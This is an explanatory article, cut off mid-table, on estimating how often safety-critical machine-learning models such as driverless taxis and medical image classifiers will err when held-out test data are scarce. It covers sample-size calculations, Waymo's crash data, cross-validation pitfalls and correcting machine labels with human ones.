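# Estimating how well a safety-critical model will generalise when held-out test data is missing

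## What a held-out test measures, and three ways it can be missing

Generalisation is how well a trained machine-learning model performs on cases outside its training. Developers usually estimate it by running the finished model on a held-out test set and counting its mistakes. The set consists of labelled cases, meaning cases with established correct answers, that the developers did not use to train or choose the model. For a safety-critical model, whose mistakes can injure or kill, the resulting error rate often goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But a suitable test set is often hardest to assemble for these models.

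Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city, and a hospital team has trained a model to find a rare disease in scans. Each taxi carries a model that uses camera and radar readings to list the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles nearby, and a missed pedestrian counts as an error. The hospital's model is an image classifier, which sorts images into classes. Each system has an operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and patients it is meant for. For the taxis, it might be all streets inside the ring road, by day and by night, except in snow. For the classifier, it might be adults whom a doctor has sent for a scan at that hospital. Someone has to estimate how often each system will err across its domain, or decide whether to trust someone else's estimate.

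### Training error, true error and the gap between them

Write f for the model, x for a case and y for its correct answer. A loss function L(y, f(x)) sets the cost of each prediction. In the simplest version the cost is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The training error is the average loss over the n cases in the training set:

training error = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

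The true error, also called risk, is the average loss over all cases from a stated population:

true error = E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here E is the average over a case (X, Y) drawn at random from that population. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) defines the generalisation gap as the true error minus the training error. Anyone with the training set can compute the training error, but they cannot compute the true error directly, because the distribution behind the cases is almost always unknown (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, *Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

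A classifier's true error depends heavily on the population over which it is measured. If one scanned patient in a hundred has the disease, a classifier that labels every scan healthy has a true error of 1% over all scanned patients and 100% over those with the disease. A safety claim for the classifier therefore needs at least two error rates, one for missed cases and one for false alarms.

Training error alone can be worthless as a guide to how a model will perform on new data. A classifier that memorises the diagnosis for every training scan and returns "healthy" for any other scan has zero training error, but misses every new patient who is ill. Real neural networks can come close to this. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network called Inception on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in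 ten classes, and trained it again after replacing every label with a random one. Both versions got 100% of their training images right, so an assessor could not have told them apart by training error. On new images, the version trained on true labels was right 85.75% of the time and the version trained on random labels 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

A small gap between training and test error is not reassuring by itself either. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) points out that an untrained network has a small gap because it does badly on both training cases and new ones.

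### Why an untouched test set works

The developers finish the model before testing it on any of the cases in a held-out test set. Each case is drawn at random from the population, so the model gets it wrong with a probability equal to the true error. The share of wrong predictions among n such cases is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true error, meaning that its average over many test sets drawn in the same way equals the true error.

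An unbiased estimate can still differ from the true error by chance. If the true error is 4%, we expect 8 mistakes in 200 test cases, but 5 or 11 would not be surprising. Bandeira and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of calling test error minus training error the generalisation gap. Test error only estimates the true error, and treating the two as the same can hide noise in the test set, reuse of the test data and differences between populations.

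The coin-toss argument fails on training cases because training fitted the model to those cases. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) makes the point through the law of large numbers, the theorem that averages over large samples settle near their expected value. The law does not apply to training error, which is typically lower than the true error, sometimes far lower.

It can also be unclear whether an error rate describes a model or the procedure that trained it. The taxi company wants the error rate of the finished model it will load into its cars. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) instead defines the error of the training procedure, averaged over all the training sets of a given size that might have been drawn. When the training set is small, swapping a few patients for others could have produced a noticeably different classifier, so the procedure's average error may be a poor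 guide to the error of the model actually trained.

The estimate is unbiased only if the test cases played no part in building the model and come from the population on which people will use it.

"No part" rules out using the data to choose a model as well as to train it. Developers usually train several versions of a model and pick the one that scores best on a validation set, which is a set of labelled cases kept out of training and used to choose between models or settings. The chosen model's validation score is too high on average, because luck helped it to win. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines validation data as serving partly to tune a system, and testing data as serving for an "independent evaluation" of it.

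Hardt and Recht give an extreme example of how selecting classifiers by their test scores can make error look too low, even when none of them was trained on the test cases. They start with n yes-or-no test cases and k classifiers that guess at random, discard every classifier that gets half or more of the cases wrong, and take a majority vote of the rest. The vote's error on the test cases can be below one half by an amount that grows like √(k/n), but its true error is still one half because every classifier is guessing. Google describes an everyday version in machine-learning competitions. Once a team changes its model in response to a held-out score, the model depends on the held-out data, and later scores may keep improving while the true performance does not. Training and test data can also overlap by accident, for instance when one scan of a patient goes into the training set and another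 into the test set.

The condition about population is easier to overlook, because the calculation looks the same whether or not the condition holds. A test on the hospital's own scans gives an unbiased estimate for that hospital only. Hardt and Recht write that generalisation in the textbook sense concerns more data from the same source, and that good performance there is no reason to expect good performance elsewhere. A difference between the population a model learned from and the one it is used on is called distribution shift. Hardt and Recht's book gives the example of a collection of handwritten digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students. If the finished model is to read students' handwriting, that test set is the right one despite the mismatch, because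 test cases have to match the model's use, not its training data.

Medical regulators want both conditions met. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, a set of principles on the UK government's website, calls for training sets that are independent of test sets. It also calls for adequately sized datasets that sufficiently represent the intended patients' characteristics, such as age, sex and ethnicity. The January 2025 international version keeps both principles, according to RAPS's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025).

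### Three situations that people call a lack of test data

Sometimes there are no labelled cases to spare. Suppose the hospital has scans of only 60 patients with the disease. Setting 20 aside for testing would take a third of the positive examples out of training and make the classifier worse. *Introduction to Machine Learning* gives medicine as its example of a field where data are so difficult or expensive to acquire that sparing some for a test set is not a reasonable option.

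In other projects, a proper test set exists but is too small to support the claim. The taxi company may have driven a million test miles in the right city, with the finished software, without injuring anyone. This record is weak evidence that the fleet causes fewer than one injury per ten million miles, because a fleet with three times that injury rate would probably also have driven a million miles without an injury.

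There may also be plenty of labelled cases, but from the wrong place or time. After some years the company has millions of labelled street scenes from its first city, and it wants to open in a second city where the streets are narrower and snow stays on the ground all winter. It can use those scenes to compute an error rate to several decimal places, but only for the first city.

A remedy for one of these shortages often does nothing for another. Cross-validation splits the labelled cases into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The hospital can then use all 60 patients for the final classifier and still obtain an estimate. But that estimate is still based on only 60 patients, and it doesn't show how the classifier would perform at the hospital across town. Similarly, more driving in the first city reduces uncertainty only about that city.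 A team with 60 patients that hopes to sell its classifier abroad has all three shortages at once: no cases to spare for testing, too few for a strong claim, and none from the intended buyers.

### Which model, how often, and this prediction

A developer may want to know which of several models is best, how often a model errs, or whether to trust a particular prediction. A large held-out test set can help with several such questions at once, while a substitute usually helps with fewer.

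Ranking models is the least demanding use of a held-out test. A measure that put every model's error at half its true value would still rank the models correctly, but it would be dangerous in a safety case. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how benchmarks are built around ranking: developers may use the training set however they like, and their models are then ranked on the test set. A correct ranking doesn't show that any model is safe enough, since the best of five taxi models may still miss too many cyclists.

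Bayesian methods can rank models without any test cases. They use probability distributions over a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The prior is the distribution before seeing the data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Suppose a model's only parameter is the share of patients with a certain dark spot on their scan who have the disease, and this share can only be 20% or 80%. A doctor with no opinion gives each value a prior probability of one half. The doctor then sees three scans with the spot, and all three patients have the disease. That outcome has probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if the share is 80% and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is 20%, so the posterior probability that the share is 80% is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98%.

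A doctor who began at 99 to 1 in favour of 20% would see the same three patients and end at about 39% for 80%. With so few cases the prior carries much of the answer, which is awkward for a rare disease. Bandeira and colleagues give a formula for the same balance in the case of a noisy measurement, where the prior centres on zero. The best linear estimate is the reading multiplied by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

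so that a very noisy reading counts for little and the estimate stays near the prior. Bayesian evidence, the probability a model gives to the training data averaged over its prior, depends on the prior too.

A model's error rate is specific to a population, so estimating it requires either labelled cases from that population or an assumption that stands in for them. Developers can measure disagreement between models without knowing the correct answers, which makes it a natural candidate for estimating error where labels are missing. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which have memorised the same random labels agree on the training images and differ substantially on unseen ones. To estimate error from disagreement, a developer has to assume or check that disagreement tracks error where the model will be used.

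Even if a classifier is known to err on 2% of scans, a doctor cannot tell from that rate whether it is wrong about the scan in front of her. Uncertainty quantification methods estimate how likely each prediction is to be wrong. A model is calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right. If a calibrated classifier gives 50 scans a confidence of 90%, about 45 of those predictions should be right. Developers often adjust the confidence figures using a calibration set of labelled cases kept out of training for that purpose, so this remedy also uses up labelled data.

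A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell ill patients from healthy ones. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a classifier that labels every scan healthy with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated but misses every ill patient. Calibration, like an error rate, also depends on the population, so a model that is calibrated at one hospital may be overconfident at another.

Each substitute for a held-out test addresses some of these questions and leaves the others open.

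| Method | What it does | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation and similar uses of a small sample | Tests on labelled cases that take turns at being left out of training | Which model is better; roughly how often it errs |
| Bayesian evidence | Scores each model by the probability it gives to the training data | Which model is better |
| PAC-Bayes certificate | Computes from the training data an upper limit on true error that holds with a stated probability | How often this model errs, at most |
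| Uncertainty quantification | Attaches a confidence or a set of possible answers to each case | Whether to trust this prediction |
| Label-free estimate | Estimates accuracy on cases from the place of use whose correct answers are unknown | How often this model errs there |
| Search in simulation | Looks for rare failures in artificial scenes | How this model fails; how often, only if the simulated scenes match real ones |

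## Working out how many test cases a safety claim needs

The hospital team would like to say that its classifier rarely misses the disease, and the taxi company that its cars rarely kill anyone. Nobody can work out how much testing such a claim needs until the developers have settled four things:

1. What counts as a failure, and what counts as one chance to fail. For the classifier, each patient with the disease is one chance, and a "healthy" label is a failure. For the taxis, each mile is one chance, and a failure might be any crash in which someone dies.
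2. The highest failure rate the claim tolerates, written p below.
3. The confidence. At 95% confidence, a model whose failure rate is exactly p has at most a 5% chance of passing the test.
4. The population the test cases come from, which for a safety claim should be the operating domain.

The probability that a model is safe after a pass at 95% confidence depends partly on the prior, which is how likely the model was to be safe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

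### The calculation

Take a test that allows no failures. A model with failure rate p gets through one case with probability 1 − p, and through n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The test is strict enough if this probability is at most 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

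The top of the fraction is −2.996, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p, so the sample needs about 3/p cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, n cases without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A test can allow some failures if it is longer. The chance that a model with failure rate p fails at most k times in n cases is a sum of binomial probabilities, and the test needs an n large enough that

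Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. No short formula gives n, so a computer raises n until the inequality holds. To show a miss rate below 1%, the hospital needs these numbers of diseased patients:

| Misses allowed | Diseased patients needed | Shortcut for small p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3.00/p |
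| 1 | 473 | 4.74/p |
| 2 | 628 | 6.30/p |
| 3 | 773 | 7.75/p |

The team has to choose its row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 299 patients, sees one miss, and extends the test to 473, hoping for no more misses. A classifier that misses exactly 1% of patients then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

The cases also have to be independent. Ten scans of one patient don't count as ten cases, because a classifier that misses the disease in one scan will probably miss it in the others.

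### How many patients the hospital needs

The hospital has 60 patients with the disease. If it sets 20 aside for testing and the classifier finds the disease in all of them, it can claim only that the miss rate is below 13.9%. With 30 test patients and no misses, the limit falls to about 9.5%. Testing on all 60 without a miss would lower it only to 4.9% and leave no patients for training.

To find 299 patients with the disease, the hospital would need about 30,000 scans if one in every hundred came from a diseased patient. If it screened the general population for a disease that affects one person in 2,000, it would need an average of 299 × 2,000 people, or about 600,000. Roughly half of screening programmes of this size would find fewer than 299 cases. Doctors would also have to establish the true diagnosis of people whom the classifier labelled healthy, or its misses would go unnoticed.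 False alarms are much easier to measure because nearly all of the 600,000 people are healthy.

Hospitals can avoid most of this work by pooling known cases from their archives. But these are cases that doctors eventually found. If the archives lack early or faint cases, the test will overstate how well the classifier would perform in screening, however many archived scans it includes.

A sample of 299 is also the smallest that could support the claim, and a good classifier can easily fail the test. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the tolerated rate, has only a 22% chance of classifying 299 patients without a miss. With a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A team that wants a good chance of passing should pick a lower row of the table and find more patients.

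Making the claim for each subgroup separately multiplies the number of test cases needed. If a regulator wants a miss rate below 1% for each sex in each of three age bands, each of the six groups needs its own 299 diseased patients, or 1,794 in total. At a prevalence of one in 2,000, finding that many means screening about 3.6 million people. If one group makes up a tenth of all diseased patients, the team has to find about 2,990 diseased patients to get 299 from that group. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1% would have only a 17% chance of passing all six groups without a miss.

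If release depends on all six groups passing, 299 patients in each group are enough, because a group with too high a miss rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. The team needs more patients if it may drop the groups that fail and advertise the classifier for the rest. If the true miss rate were 1% in every group, at least one group would pass 26% of the time with 299 patients per group. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 475 patients per group.

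### How many miles the taxi company needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, when 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Putting p = 0.0000000109 into the zero-failure formula shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

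That distance would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To show that they are better, Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet with a death rate 20% lower than the human one. At 95% confidence, they found that it would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance. The same hundred cars would take 518 years to drive the larger distance. Injuries and crashes are more frequent, so they need far fewer miles:

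| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with none, to show a rate no higher | Miles for an 80% chance of showing a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The arithmetic is correct, but the figures depend on several choices, including the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the requirement from 275 million miles to about 64 million, while 99% confidence would raise it to about 420 million.

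The assumed improvement over human drivers matters much more. For a fleet 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at 215 billion miles. For a fleet with a death rate 80% lower, the binomial calculation gives about 580 million miles. A test of that length could allow two deaths, and the fleet would have an 87% chance of passing. The "billions of miles" that people often quote from the RAND report therefore apply to a fleet modestly better than human drivers.

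The benchmark is rough too. It covers all roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate Kalra and Paddock put at about 20 times the overall rate. It has also fallen from 1.73 in 1994. They treated it as exactly known, and say that allowing for its uncertainty would require even more miles. However, the benchmark counts each death once, even when the crash involved two or three vehicles, so a taxi company that counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars will look worse against it than it should.

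Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before driverless cars are released, that they would cause few enough deaths and injuries. Google's fleet, then 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

### The same problem in older software

Software engineers had reached a similar conclusion two decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) studied programs such as flight controls, treating each input as one chance to fail. They examined a required failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. The expected wait for one failure is about 1.14 million years when testing a single copy of the system, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel.

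Engineers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to a program's failure rate as testers find and fix bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. One program's failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% by the sixth bug. According to the fitted curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

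Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why testing has diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining bugs cause failures only rarely. Fixing one of these takes a long time and improves the program only slightly. In their example, a command and control system, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units.

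*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, by Ashmore (2014) of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

The pessimism applies less when the target is looser. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the US death rate is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours of driving. The flight-control target is more than 2,000 times stricter, so a large taxi fleet can at least approach the mileage it needs. The classifier's 1% target is looser still. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can check a system that rarely receives inputs if they can run the tests much faster than real use. The hospital's classifier qualifies because it could process 299 scans in minutes, though finding 299 patients whose diagnosis is certain is the bottleneck.

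### What Waymo's miles now support

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. Waymo's safety data page has since raised the total to 271.3 million miles through June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares them with human driving in the same areas, leaving out freeways. Waymo publishes the differences and percentages, from which the approximate counts follow:

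| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The comparison holds up under a binomial test, even though it rests on only three crashes. A fleet expected to have 7.75 such crashes would have three or fewer only 5% of the time. Even if Waymo was that lucky, its underlying rate would still be about 87% below the human one, provided the human figure of 58 is right.

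The figure for human drivers is the weaker part of the comparison. Waymo builds it from police reports and, for crashes with any injury, corrects for the roughly 32% that drivers don't report, a share it acknowledges may vary by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of US motor insurers, provides an outside check in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The researchers still relied on Waymo for the mileage and on their own judgement about which crashes a person would report.

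Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the average human-driven car is older and lacks automatic braking, so much of the gap may come from the vehicle rather than the driving software. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims across 25 million miles than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars also drive some miles without a passenger who could get hurt, but airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off are down by about as much as injury crashes. These results make a strong case that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where most of the miles were driven.

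The data do not yet support a comparable claim about deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, and publishes no separate figure. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record without a death would fall just short of the RAND requirement. Waymo's record includes a death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

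In August 2026, after the period Waymo has analysed, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo taxi in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Both deaths count if a failure is any fatal crash involving a taxi, but perhaps neither does if the taxi must have caused the death. The company would have to choose the definition before looking at the record.

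New cities have the same shortage on a smaller scale. By March, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of no serious crashes. By the rule of three, a crash-free record becomes convincing once human drivers would have had about three serious crashes over the same distance, and Atlanta's 8.6 million miles to June correspond to about 1.9. Early figures can also be uncertain. In Austin, where the sample was small, the IIHS study put Waymo's crash rate 4% above that of human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* counts 15 American cities with Waymo service, ten more than the analysis covers.

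Some failures don't cause a crash, so they don't show up in crash counts or injury rates. In one such case in Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly said no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

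Waymo drove these 271 million miles in a service already on public roads, so none of them was available when it first had to decide whether to carry passengers without a driver. Waymo describes the figures as a check after deployment, and says that it bases each release on a separate safety framework and safety case. The mileage therefore does not refute Kalra and Paddock, who doubted that a company could collect such evidence before release. A company that launches its first driverless taxis next year will also lack this evidence, unless it can show that Waymo's record applies to its own cars.

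### After an update, a new city or a new scanner

Every formula in this section treats the n cases as draws with the same failure rate. A software update changes the model, while a new city or scanner changes the cases it has to handle. If either changes the failure rate, the cases tested earlier no longer count towards a claim about the updated model or the new setting.

Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much harm a bad fix could do. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the new version for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They also held that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no method for converting a reliability figure from one environment to another.

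Mixing old and new cases can hide the problem. Suppose the hospital will soon use a new scanner for every patient. It tests its classifier on 250 diseased patients from the old scanner and 49 from the new one, and the classifier misses none. The 299 patients together are enough to claim a miss rate below 1% for patients in that mixture, but the 49 from the new scanner support only a claim below 5.9%.

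Waymo pools miles from many software releases. The company argues that splitting them would leave too few miles in each group for a useful comparison, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. It adds that safety researchers routinely group products that differ much more, such as automatic braking systems from several manufacturers.

This is a good defence of Waymo's claim about the effect of its service so far. It would be weaker if Waymo used the pooled figures to make claims about next week's release, which it does not. Such claims would need an argument that the new version is similar enough to the old ones, and the crash total cannot show that.

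A large fleet can check a new release quickly for some outcomes. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have fewer than three at their past rate. If the whole fleet switched to a release as bad as a human driver, the difference would be noticeable within a week or two. A clean record would take almost four weeks to become convincing for serious injuries, and about 16 months for deaths.

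Showing that a release is no worse than its predecessor is harder. At Waymo's past rate, a release five times as likely to cause a serious crash would cause only about one a month, and none in 40% of months.

Changes in where the cars drive raise the same difficulty. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. It had paused its freeway service in May because of trouble around construction. The published comparison covers only surface streets, so hundreds of millions of miles on those streets offered little assurance about how the cars would handle a closed freeway ramp.

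When the hospital updates its classifier, it can run the new version on the same 299 stored scans, but the taxi company can repeat its miles only in simulation. If the developers changed the classifier because of a miss among the 299, though, they need scans from new patients to show that the change worked. An assessor who thinks the change was probably harmless can still give the old cases some weight. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to do this, but it requires the assessor to state how confident they are that the change was harmless.

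## Getting a usable estimate from a small labelled sample

The hospital team needs 299 diseased patients to show a miss rate below 1%, but it has 60. It could rotate those patients between training and testing, using each one for both. If unlabelled cases are plentiful, it could have a machine label them and use a few human labels to correct for the machine's errors. It could also combine the test results with what engineers had good reason to believe about the system beforehand. Each approach requires an assumption that an ordinary held-out test does not need.

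### Cross-validation and how to split the data

In k-fold cross-validation, the team divides its patients at random into k groups, or folds, usually five or ten, and each fold takes a turn as the test data. With ten folds, each classifier learns from 54 of the 60 diseased patients and faces the other six. The estimate is the average loss over all n patients:

CV error = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f₍₁₎(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f₍ₙ₎(xₙ))]

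Here f₍ᵢ₎ is the classifier that trained without patient i's fold. Afterwards the team trains the classifier it will actually use on all 60.

All of a patient's scans must go in the same fold. If the team assigns scans to folds individually, a classifier can score well by recognising the anatomy of patients it trained on. The taxi company should likewise keep all the frames from a drive in one fold, because video frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

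Information can also leak during data preparation. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of normalising a whole dataset before splitting it. Any step that learns from the data has to be repeated in each round, using only the training folds.

Choosing the model's settings without using the test fold takes a second loop. Within each round, the team runs a separate cross-validation on the training folds, picks the settings that do best there, and then tests on the fold left out. This is what nested cross-validation usually means. Without the inner loop, luck inflates the score of the winning settings, and the effect can be large in a small sample. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other session so that the expected accuracy was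 50%. He then tried almost 50 standard ways of analysing them. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With four sessions, they went as high as 71%.

An easy way to check for leaks is to shuffle the diagnoses at random among the patients and rerun the whole procedure several times. If the average accuracy stays above chance, information is leaking from the training folds into the test.

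### Cross-validation describes a way of training

Cross-validation tests k classifiers, none of which is the final model that the hospital uses. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, studied linear regression by ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise. They proved that, once the input measurements are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error. The analyst would learn just as much about that error by cross-validating on new outcomes for the same inputs. Cross-validation is better at estimating the average error of models trained on many datasets of the same size.

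The proof covers only the linear model. In simulations with logistic regression, the estimate tracked the final model's error only weakly, and it would be unwise to assume a deep network behaves better. If a few wrong diagnoses spoiled the hospital's final training run, cross-validation could still return a good figure, because it estimates how well this way of training works with about 60 patients, not how well the one classifier in the safety case works.

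Each classifier in the test was trained on 54 diseased patients instead of 60, so the estimate also tends to be slightly too high, which is the safe direction.

### How wide the error bars are

Varoquaux found that cross-validated accuracy from about 100 cases was at least 10 percentage points too high about 5% of the time, and at least 10 points too low just as often. This held in brain-imaging data and in simulations with a true accuracy of 75%. Binomial sampling error alone would give about 7 points instead of 10. The median sample size in the 642 brain-imaging studies he collected was 89.

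The obvious way to calculate error bars for cross-validation is to divide the standard deviation of the individual losses by √n. This makes them too short because it treats the losses as independent, when any two rounds share most of their training patients and so tend to have correlated errors. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 measurements each, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. *Validating the Validation* (2019) reports similarly optimistic error bars for AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one.

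Bates and colleagues also propose a remedy. Confusingly, they call it nested cross-validation too, although its purpose is to get the width of the interval right:

1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the rest.
2. Train a model on the rest, test it on the fold set aside, and square the difference between its error there and the cross-validation estimate.
3. Subtract the part of that squared difference that comes from the small size of the fold.
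4. Repeat for every fold and many random splits, then average.

The method estimates how far a cross-validation result typically is from the true value. In a simulation with 90 cases, it cut the share of intervals that missed the true value from 28% to 13%, but made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide. It can require over a thousand training runs, which is practical for a small statistical model but hardly for a large network.

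Changing how the data are split does not help much. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) derives an exact formula that separates the noise due to sampling patients from the noise due to assigning them to folds. For a given share of training data, every scheme has the same sampling noise. K-fold adds almost no assignment noise because it uses each patient equally, while repeated random splits add some. To a first approximation, the number of folds does not affect the noise.

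Suppose the hospital's cross-validation produces three misses among its 60 diseased patients, a miss rate of 5%. If these were 60 independent tests of one classifier, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 12.4%. Even that claim is too strong, because cross-validation results are not independent tests of one classifier.

### Missing and misleading intervals in medical imaging

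Medical imaging papers often report no error bars. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 221 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours, from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, a leading venue in the field. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals. The study reconstructed intervals for 77 papers and found a median width of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up.

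Christodoulou and colleagues' 2025 study estimated how often such a lead could be luck. In 86% of the classification papers, they found a more than 5% probability that the winning method was not really better. The median test set held 500 images, and showing a one-percentage-point improvement would take at least eight times as many. They had to estimate how often competing models are right on the same images, because the papers rarely report it, but the conclusion held across the range of values they tried.

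An interval can also be unreliable when the sample is small. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) took 24 imaging tasks with 19 models each, fitted a distribution to each model's results, and drew thousands of artificial test sets from it. Since they knew the true performance under each distribution, they could count how often an interval contained it. Reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task, the performance measure and the method. Measures that give every class equal weight needed more cases than measures that pool all classes, which is a problem when the disease is rare.

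The bootstrap, a popular method for estimating uncertainty, can mislead, especially when the classifier is good. It draws new test sets at random from the existing one and measures how much the result varies. If the hospital tests 20 diseased patients and the classifier misses none, every redrawn set also has no misses, so the bootstrap interval for the miss rate runs from 0% to 0%. The exact binomial method gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 13.9%.

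### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

A taxi company that wants to know how often its perception model misses a pedestrian can record far more street scenes than people can check. It could label the recordings with a larger, slower model that also uses footage of what happened next. That model makes mistakes too, so the resulting error rate may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates et al., 2023) introduced a method that measures the labelling model's bias on a small human-labelled sample and corrects the error rate for it.

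Let y be 1 if a human finds that the taxi's model missed the pedestrian and 0 otherwise, and let m(x) be the labeller's verdict on the same question. With N machine-labelled scenes and n human-labelled ones, the estimator, as *PERRY* (2025) writes it out, is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ m(xⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ [yᵢ − m(xᵢ)]

The first sum runs over the machine-labelled scenes, and the second over the human-labelled ones. When the two sets are separate random samples, the variance of the estimate is

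Var(y − m)/n + Var(m)/N

An estimate from human labels alone has variance Var(y)/n, so if N is very large, the method helps when y − m varies less than y does.

Suppose the labeller reports misses in 4.3% of 100,000 scenes. People check another 1,000 scenes and find 50 misses, while the labeller flags 40. The correction is one percentage point, and the estimate is 5.3%. How precise this is depends on which 40 scenes the labeller flagged:

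| In the 1,000 human-checked scenes | Good labeller | Poor labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Real misses flagged, out of 50 | 36 | 5 |
| False flags | 4 | 35 |
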